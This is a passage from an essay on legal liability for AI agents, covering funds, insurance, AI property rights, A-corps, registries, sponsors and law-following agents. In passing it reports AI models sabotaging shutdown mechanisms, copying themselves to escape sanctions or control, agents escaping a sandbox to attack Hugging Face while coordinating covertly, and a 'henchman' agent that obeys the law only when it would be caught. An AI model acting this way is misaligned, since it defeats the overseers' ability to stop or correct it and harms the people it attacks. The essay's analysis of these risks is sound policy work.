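Whether this is an improvement depends on who owned the agent. If nobody did, the neighbours have $50,000 that they would otherwise have had to search for. If the owner is alive and has $2 million, the fund could leave the neighbours worse off. Today they could sue her for the full $200,000 if she was careless, but a cap on the Roman model would limit them to $50,000. A legislature that wants the fund should therefore leave out the cap and make the fund the minimum that victims can recover.

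The Roman fund also covered mainly business debts. If a slave injured someone or damaged property, a different rule let the owner either pay the damages or hand over the slave. Handing over the drone agent would do little to compensate a vineyard owner.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo describes the *peculium* as a "proto-limited liability company", but objects that long-discarded slave law is a poor basis for the proposal. The objection is right, but the proposal doesn't need slave law. Compulsory car insurance is a closer precedent, and legislators already understand it.

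Insurance would work better than a fund for the two farms. A $1 million policy would pay both in full. The insurer would still have an office and staff after the owner died, and it would have a reason to watch the agent, raise the premium after a bad season or insist on a way to switch it off. The agent might pay the premium from its own wallet.

Insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate harm, however. If an agent invented a story about a company, the insurer might say it did so deliberately, and the claimant would again have to argue about whether software can intend anything. A statute could prevent this by requiring the insurer to pay regardless of the agent's apparent motive.

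### Giving an agent something to lose

A fund pays victims whether or not the agent takes any notice of it. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a more ambitious proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that giving advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs would make them less likely to harm people.

They are writing about systems at least as capable as humans whose goals differ from ours. They model the situation as a game in which humans and an AI each choose between attacking the other and leaving it alone. For humans, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first:

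| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Either way, the AI does better by attacking. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would give them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the payoffs.

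Threatening a fine does not deter an AI that already expects humans to switch it off if they can, because no penalty would leave it worse off than that. A bare right not to be switched off doesn't reliably help either, because humans would struggle to convince the AI that they would keep honouring that right as its abilities grew.

If courts enforce an AI's bargains, a long series of trades can be worth more to it than whatever it could seize in one attack. For example, the AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. Both sides would gain, and they could trade again the next month. As Leibo and colleagues summarise the argument, an AI with property has something to lose, so a court can deter it as it would a company.

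Leibo and colleagues want to be able to give an agent duties but few rights, much as the law treats a ship. That is enough to compensate a victim from whatever assets the agent uses. But if Salib and Goldstein are right, it won't deter the agent, because an agent can be deterred only if it owns something and is free to spend it.

### Does the agent care about the money?

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), a later article with Yonathan Arbel, Salib and Goldstein write that a penalty can work only if it hinders the agent's goals and the agent learns of it. The law must also punish the right agent, which is much harder with software than with people.

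Kolt doubts the first condition, because AI agents do not by default value money or freedom. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent needs computing power for whatever it is trying to do, and computing power costs money. An agent that plans competently will therefore avoid actions that would empty its account, even if it doesn't value money for its own sake or fear anything.

This is plausible for an agent with a long project and a limited budget, such as those in the Harvard vending-machine study, but less so for an agent with a different kind of goal. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor had been instructed to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated being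 reported as more conflict, so punishing it gave it what it had been told to seek.

The MJ Rathbun agent's operator had told it to fix bugs and write about them, and it isn't obvious that losing $500 would have mattered to that goal. One agent with unusual instructions can't show that deterrence fails in general, but it suggests that a penalty's effect depends on the goal somebody gave the agent, which a court often won't know.

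A developer could build agents to care about money, but Kolt warns that such an agent might put its own funds ahead of its user's interests. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, which is often the quickest way to stop it from doing harm. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs.

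### Does it expect to be caught?

Software can read a statute in seconds, so foreseeing the penalty may look like the easy condition. But a penalty deters only if it is likely enough and large enough. Suppose a profit-seeking agent with a $50,000 fund can make $15,000 from a fraud, and estimates a 20% chance that a court will take the whole fund. Its expected loss is:

0.20 × $50,000 = $10,000

The fraud is still worth committing. The chance of losing the fund would have to be above 30% before honesty paid better.

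Raising the fine doesn't help, because the agent can't lose more than the $50,000 it has. A mistake that costs other people $1 million is no worse for the agent than one that costs them $50,000, and once it owes $50,000 it has no financial reason to be careful. Small companies with limited liability create the same problem, but their directors also risk going to prison or losing their careers, which an agent does not.

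### Can it escape by copying itself?

Arbel and colleagues explain the third condition with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, the authorities punish Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment has no effect on Betty. Punishment works even less well if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, because Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before the court can take them. To deter the twins, a court has to know whether they are indifferent to each other or acting as a team.

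With agents, the court would have to know whether each copy takes into account what happens to the others. In the Palisade experiments, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy, which hints that some do. If this holds more widely, the threat of losing one copy would do less to deter an agent that has a spare.

Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that clones itself to avoid a sanction to a "phoenix company", which a trader sets up to carry on the old business without its debts. Copying is also getting easier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 report in which Anthropic warns that models may soon be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre.

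Arbel and colleagues try to avoid having to count copies by attaching liability to property. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would have its own money and a secure digital certificate, and anything an AI did with that certificate would count as the company's act. If 17 copies of a model work for one A-corp and one of them commits a fraud, the victim sues the A-corp and doesn't need to find out which copy did it. A new copy starts with no money, so the A-corp can only fund it by giving up some of its own. The AI systems in charge would have good reason to watch one another, because one careless copy could bankrupt the company.

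This proposal is the most promising answer to the copying problem, but it works only while the money stays where a court can reach it. An agent that expects to lose a lawsuit could first send its funds to a wallet in another country. Courts can reverse such transfers between ordinary companies, but to recover the agent's funds they would again need the wallet's keys. The proposal also relies on hosts and sellers refusing to deal with agents outside the system, which is a matter for registration.

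An A-corp must have a human owner, so it is not designed for ownerless agents. It would still help when an owner died. The newsletter company would remain on a public register, the supplier could sue it by name, and the dead man's shares would pass to his heirs. An ordinary company would have achieved much the same if he had formed one.

### Who benefits from a new defendant?

Arbel and colleagues defend holding AI agents liable by imagining a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They argue that it would be absurd if the law could punish only Walmart. But a human employee can go to prison, and even if he has no money, holding him responsible takes nothing away from the victims. If an AI employee became a legal person, its employer might be able to shift the blame onto it.

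Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. If chatbots had been legal persons, the tribunal could not have dismissed the argument so easily. The software firm in the Truckee case could then set up each heating agent as a separate person with $5,000, and tell the neighbour with the flooded flat that the agent was responsible for her $30,000 loss. She would win against the agent but recover only $5,000. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy might not help her, because the firm would be blaming another legal person, which the statute allows.

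Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for the owners of A-corps, partly to encourage people to use them. They rely on courts to make owners pay when they have left the company with too little money or used it to hide a fraud. US courts can do this, which is known as piercing the corporate veil, but the process is slow and its outcome is hard to predict, and someone with a $25,000 claim may not be able to afford to try. Arbel and colleagues also say that legislators could remove the limit if experience showed that owners were escaping too much liability, but it would be safer to start without the limit.

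Restricting personhood to agents that have no identifiable owner would protect the Truckee neighbour, since her software firm is easy to identify. But it would reward operators for hiding their identity. They would escape the liability they would otherwise bear for everything the agent did, and their victims could claim only against the agent's wallet. A legislature could address this by making the agent's liability additional to its operator's, so that a victim who later identified the operator could still collect from him whatever the wallet had not covered.

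Personhood might also bring rights that nobody intended to grant. US companies began as a convenient way to own property and do business, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court held that the government could not restrict their independent spending on elections. Legislators can choose which parts of the bundle to give, as Leibo and colleagues would point out, but a constitutional court may later add other rights, and people attached to a companion AI may campaign for them.

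Salib and Goldstein address a more serious danger, that an AI with property rights could use its earnings to buy computing power or weapons until it was strong enough to attack without fearing the consequences. They respond that without rights, the attack would probably have come sooner, and that the law could withdraw an AI's rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. The first reply depends on their model, in which conflict is practically certain if nothing changes, and they acknowledge that some of their conclusions are sensitive to the payoffs. Someone who thinks peace is likely anyway has much less reason to accept the risk of granting rights. The argument also gives almost no reason to grant rights to a newsletter agent, which couldn't threaten humanity even if it had its own money.

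### Acting against a thing without making it a person

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) makes the strongest legal objection to using ships as a precedent. It distinguishes two kinds of person that discussions of AI often confuse. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and a legislature can abolish them. Non-fictional persons, such as humans, exist independently of the law, which only recognises them. International lawyers call that recognition legal identity, and it brings basic rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. A proposal to make an agent liable for damages concerns fictional personhood, while a campaign to protect an AI from deletion for its own sake concerns non-fictional personhood.

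On their account, an action in rem against a ship neither recognises the ship as an agent nor holds it responsible. They give the example of *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), in which the court decided who could take the wine without holding the casks responsible for anything. They make a similar point about rivers, where the legal person is an organisation with duties concerning the river, and the river itself remains a thing.

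Their account fits the casks better than it fits some of the older American shipping cases. In *The China*, the ship was liable although its owners probably were not, so its liability was more than a way of reaching them. But the ship didn't gain any rights by being held liable, and nobody thought it had made a decision. Leibo and colleagues can still cite ships as proof that the law is flexible, but not as an example of the law holding a machine to account for its choices.

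This objection makes the parts supplier's problem easier to solve. If a court can sell a ship without treating it as a person, it could also sell an agent's wallet, domain name and subscriber list. Congress would only have to authorise claims against this property, as it did for domain names in 1999. Together with compulsory insurance, such a claim would give the supplier nearly everything it could get by suing the agent as a person. It wouldn't let the agent make contracts or own property, but the supplier doesn't need it to do either.

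The argument may differ for more advanced systems. Alexander and colleagues expect that treating some future AI systems as objects could produce contradictory law, for example when people try to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance. Those questions have little to do with paying for damage, and a legislature can settle them separately.

### Laws that forbid AI personhood

Every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter treats AI systems as legal objects, according to Alexander and colleagues, and several US states have legislated to keep it that way. Idaho barred the granting of personhood to AI in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI in 2024.

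All three laws cover parts of nature as well as software, and Utah's list includes bodies of water, land, plants and animals. The laws' sponsors were probably thinking about rivers like the Whanganui at least as much as about ownerless agents.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. In 2018 more than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the idea. By 2020 the Parliament had dropped it and taken the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

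The American statutes would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal in those three states, since an AI that is not a person can't own property or enforce a contract there. Their effect on A-corps is less clear, because the legal person would be a company, which the states already recognise, and the statutes don't specify who may run it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would close that gap by also forbidding AI systems to manage companies or control property. The scheme proposed by Blycha and colleagues should be compatible with all of these laws, because it registers each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person.

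An Idaho court could still let a claimant proceed against an agent's money if a statute allowed it, because seizing a wallet doesn't grant legal personhood. A state that bars suits against agents has more reason to provide this alternative, but none of the three laws does.

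## Can registration, required sponsors or built-in legal limits close the gap in advance?

When the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, he had no register where he could look up its operator. Legislators could change this by requiring people to register their agents, or by requiring a person or company to be responsible for each one. They could also require developers to build agents that refuse to break the law.

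### What a registration would record

A claimant can find a company through its public registration. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that AI agents need a similar register. If the law makes an agent's user or developer liable for what the agent does, a victim has to be able to find out who that user or developer is.

Chan and colleagues' *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent, from certification, which means vouching for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID can carry both kinds of information. Each ID is unique to one running copy, with its own user and memory, because two people can use the same model in very different ways. If an agent launches helpers, their IDs can link them to that agent.

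The public need not see anyone's name. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop that August, in which the identifier works like a number plate. It means little to a stranger, but a registry knows who is behind it. The registry can also hold a fuller profile of the agent. For the heating agent in Truckee, the profile might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Principal (whoever the agent acts for) | The flat's owner |
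| Authorisation | Control the heating, but never below 5°C; granted by the owner until 30 April |
| Bill of materials | The AI company's model, the software firm's program, and the results of safety tests |
| Purpose | Keep the heating bills low |

The neighbour could use this profile to find all three defendants, and the temperature limit would be useful evidence. A court would still have to decide which of them should pay.

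Defining what counts as one agent is harder. Arbel and colleagues note that a "single" agent is often a group of copies running on several models, and MJ Rathbun switched between models from different companies. An ID should therefore stay with the agent's account or credentials when the model changes. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu also want IDs to track agents that split, copy themselves or merge, whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

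### Who would refuse an unregistered agent?

An unregistered agent can keep running unless the businesses it depends on turn it away. Hadfield proposes that anyone who does business with an agent be required to check its registration, much as employers face penalties if they fail to check that a new employee may work in the country. Cancelling the registration would then work as an off-switch, because the agent could no longer lawfully buy or sell anything.

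Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu would start with voluntary checks that vary with the risk. A shop might ignore an agent's identity, while a bank might demand the full profile before opening an account. These checks could begin without new legislation, but a hosting company that makes money from unregistered agents would have little reason to refuse them. Some businesses will refuse agents to protect themselves. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorised. But a legal duty would be much more reliable for servers and payments.

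If GitHub had required agents to have a registered ID in February 2026, Shambaugh could have asked a court to order the registry to name the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun. But the operator could have avoided the requirement by telling the agent to pose as a human programmer. A website can turn away unregistered agents only if it recognises them as agents. Chan and colleagues doubt that a service used by both agents and ordinary software could demand an ID from every program.

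An agent that can't open a bank account could also use cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their models to refuse to make cryptocurrency payments unless a human explicitly tells them to. This might restrain an agent that started trading by itself, but it wouldn't have affected the newsletter agent, whose owner gave it a wallet on purpose.

### Checking an agent's authority before it acts

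The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, would also check what a registered agent does. The person responsible for the agent signs a mandate that states what the agent may do, partly in ordinary legal language and partly in code. Before the agent can carry out any significant action, a program called a legal interlock compares the action with the mandate, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a responsible human.

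In Truckee, the interlock would have blocked the command to turn off the heating because the command broke a clear temperature limit. A vaguer instruction, such as "keep the flat safe", would be harder to apply. If the interlock referred the decision to the owner, she might approve it without reading it, but there would at least be a record of her approval.

When agents from two organisations deal with each other, each side's interlock checks the other's credentials and refuses an agent without valid ones. This could slow down an agent that copies itself. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials, after the testers had made breaking in trivially easy. The architecture would prevent such copies from renting computers or selling services wherever businesses checked their credentials, but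 it would not stop the break-in and would have little effect on a copy that stole everything it needed.

Blycha and colleagues describe the scheme's main safety properties as design claims and have not yet published results from their ongoing simulations. They expect the benefits to grow as a larger share of agents register. This makes the early stages difficult, because the first shop to require registration would turn away almost every agent, including those with money to spend.

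A government that adopted the scheme could run its own registry but would still depend on whoever maintains the technical protocols, currently the company Nooriam. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could eventually take over the protocols. It would be sensible to make that change before making registration compulsory.

### Requiring a sponsor

A register can identify the person behind an agent without making that person liable. A sponsor rule would require someone to accept responsibility before the agent starts, as a permit holder does for a driverless fleet. The registry would reject an application without a sponsor, and hosts and payment firms would refuse to serve the agent.

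For a commercial service such as the heating agent, the software firm would be a better sponsor than the customer, because it can correct the software and buy insurance for thousands of agents at once. Anyone who assembles an agent from free software, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, would have to be its sponsor. In both cases, the sponsor should have to show that it can stop the agent, because a sponsor that had lost access to the agent might be able to pay damages but could not help someone who needed a false report taken down.

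A dishonest operator could name a company with no money as the sponsor. One protection is a surety bond, under which an insurer or similar firm promises to pay claims up to a fixed amount if the sponsor doesn't. Werbach's *Agents, Inc*, as summarised by Blycha and colleagues, proposes three levels of registration. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. Full registration adds a surety bond and a procedure for resolving disputes.

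Werbach would encourage people to register by offering limited liability. That might bring in more operators than the threat of fines would, but limited liability has the same drawback for victims here as it does in an A-corp. If registration were compulsory, legislators wouldn't need to offer this incentive.

### When the sponsor dies or dissolves

Blycha and colleagues propose that an agent lose its authority if nobody renews its credentials before they expire, or if it goes too long without contacting the system that holds its legal records. Suppose the newsletter agent's owner had to renew its credentials every 90 days. The agent would have lost its authority within three months of his death, years before it published the false report, even if nobody had noticed that he died.

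Expiring registration works only if the agent can't renew it on its own. An agent with access to its owner's email and passwords could probably click a renewal link, so the registry would need something harder to fake, such as an occasional in-person check. The server host would also have to shut the agent down when its registration expires, because the agent could otherwise keep running without legal authority.

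Switching off an agent is sometimes dangerous. If the firm behind the heating agent dissolved in January and its agents shut down, the pipes in Truckee could freeze again. Each registration should therefore specify what happens when the agent is switched off. The heating could return to an ordinary thermostat set at 10°C, and a crewless cargo boat could go to the nearest suitable port and stay there.

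For agents worth keeping, a sponsor could name a successor in advance. The successor would have to agree to the role, and would have perhaps 30 days after the sponsor's death to take over the agent, transfer it or close it down. It would be unfair to make heirs personally liable for an agent they had never heard of, so their liability should begin only if they accept the role. Until then, claims would be against the estate and the bond. The state could require a company that is closing to transfer or shut down its agents before removing the company from the register. Directors who walk away won't do this, so automatic expiry is still necessary.

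A bond would cover harm during the gap. If the newsletter agent had published its false report two months after its owner's death, a $50,000 bond would have paid half of the supplier's $100,000 loss. The supplier could also have claimed the $40,000 in the wallet if anyone could access it. The bond should stay in force for a year or two after an agent stops, because victims may not discover the damage immediately. If the premiums stopped, the bond company could warn the registry that the sponsor might be dead or insolvent.

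### Duties without personhood

Registration and sponsorship help victims find someone to hold responsible, but they don't make the agent behave lawfully. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require people to design them to obey those duties, even when a user orders them not to.

O'Keefe and colleagues call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning something that can take its own actions and owes legal duties, but need not have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties, since a small child has many rights and few duties. They compare the agent to a knife that could see it was about to be used in a murder and pull back its blade. We would still blame the attacker, but it would be reasonable to require the knife to pull back.

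In practice, the duty would work as a standard for judging how people design and use agents. If an agent lied to a customer to get money, a court could find that the agent had broken its duty without trying to fine or imprison it. The consequences would fall on the people or companies that developed, deployed or used an agent that wasn't designed to obey the law.

"Law-Following AI" warns of an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would get its user into trouble. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit. Holding the user liable might make a henchman avoid crimes that are easy to detect, but the henchman would still commit the others.

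O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with government use of AI agents. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses his sight. He can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights statute. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, he can't sue the agent because it isn't a "person" under that statute. The state may be immune from suit, and the medical staff may not be liable because they were deceived. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require an AI agent to pass a test of whether it follows the law before the government uses it.

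They are less certain about private companies, where requiring advance approval could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom. They discuss lighter measures, including making developers disclose how reliably their agents obey the law and letting people cancel contracts that a lawless agent tricked them into signing. Government agents could also refuse to deal with agents that had not passed a test, and chips could be designed to run only certified agents.

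### Who interprets the law?

Under this proposal, the agent would read laws and court decisions in ordinary language, so nobody would need to translate them into code. It would also check for changes and perhaps consult a lawyer about difficult questions. Courts would have the final say, as they do when people disagree about the law.

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic rules about harming others. They don't expect an agent to obey every law perfectly, and they would let it take some legal risks. The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows why it would need to, because an assistant that avoided all legal risk would have stayed out of Amazon's store for the five months between the first judge's injunction and the appeals court's decision to throw it out.

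The judges disagreed, so better legal knowledge would not have solved this problem. Somebody has to decide how likely an action must be to break the law before the agent refuses it. If developers decide, a company that profits from its agents' actions will be tempted to set a high threshold. A regulator could set the threshold for serious crimes and leave developers more freedom over contract terms and minor rules.

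### Can developers build agents that obey the law?

One objection is that software has no intentions or knowledge, so it can't break laws that depend on them. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court could infer an equivalent from the agent's instructions, training and written reasoning. They also suggest that lawmakers could write separate offences for AI agents without a mental element. Leaving out that element is easier to accept here than in an ordinary prosecution, because the aim is to specify how an agent should behave. A developer doesn't have to settle whether an agent "knows" anything to train it never to send the police invented tips.

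Critics also worry that giving duties to agents would let companies blame the agents. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers and users to have their own duty to ensure their agents follow the law. That answers the objection as long as a statute adds this duty to the company's existing liability. Otherwise, other companies might have more success than Air Canada did in arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

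A more serious, practical difficulty is that current training methods provide no strong guarantee that an agent will obey the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. They cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid illegal activity, as a sign that the industry considers law-abiding agents a realistic goal. But in July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the research organisation METR found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack and more than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate.

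Even a reliable method of building in legal limits wouldn't bind everyone, because someone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing illegal requests. Built-in limits are therefore most useful against accidents and users who rely on commercial models.

Built-in legal limits do have one advantage, which is that an agent's training continues to affect what it does after its owner dies. The newsletter agent might still have published the false report if it believed the report was true. But if the supplier had then sent it a court ruling, a law-following agent could have taken down the report, published a correction and paid the supplier $40,000, using keys that nobody else had. The agent would need a reliable way to check that the ruling was real, or fraudsters could empty its wallet with a forged one.

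### Privacy, open-source software and small users

Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to real people could expose whistleblowers or help someone harass an agent's user. If an ID system also logged what agents did, a leak could show criminals which agents were worth attacking. Hadfield and colleagues would reduce these risks by storing sensitive information with a neutral third party, which would release it only through a legal process after an agent had caused harm. This protects people from curious strangers, but much less from a government that controls the courts and wants to find its critics.

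A certificate can also create false confidence. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. They cite research that found the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate.

The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can't know who installs it, so a rule that made them register every copy could end free distribution. It would be better to make the person running an agent register it when it first opens an account, spends money or contacts strangers. Someone who only uses an agent to sort photographs on a home computer would not have to register it.

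Bonds would be hardest on small users. At 2% a year, the premium on a $50,000 bond would be $1,000. A large company could easily afford that, but a student who spends $20 a month on an agent would pay more than four times as much for the bond as for the agent. Legislators could exempt agents with low spending limits and reserve bonds for those that control dangerous equipment or large sums. But an agent with a low spending limit can still do harm, as MJ Rathbun did with a free blog.

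### Legislation and standards

The US bill closest to these proposals is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. He published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. He cited the attack in support of the bill. The bill covers agents that act for consumers. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require that users can limit and withdraw an agent's authority, and that agents keep records of their actions.

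CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the draft bill would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, create a registry of companies that sell agent software. Those companies would certify their privacy and security protections. The registry would not list individual agents, and it is a poor fit for someone who assembles an agent from free software.

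The stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, a draft bill from Senator Mark Warner's office, is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch between online services. Competition matters for registration too, because a large shop could use identity checks as an excuse to exclude rival companies' agents. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, although Warner could reintroduce it.

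The bill would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify standards for authenticating agents. NIST had already published a concept paper in February 2026 on using existing identity and authorisation standards for AI agents, mainly those that organisations run on their own systems. Such standards could help a bank confirm which company's agent was requesting access. They would be voluntary and wouldn't oblige anyone to take responsibility for the agent.

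The EU's AI Act requires registration for AI systems in categories it treats as high-risk, such as some systems used in hiring. Blycha and colleagues think this requirement probably misses most agents. Registration also records only the system and its provider, without checking what the system later does.

Argentina and Delaware are considering a different approach, according to Hadfield and colleagues. President Javier Milei has sent Argentina's Congress a proposal for companies like A-corps, and Delaware introduced a similar plan for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026. An operator who wanted to stay hidden could choose not to form such a company.
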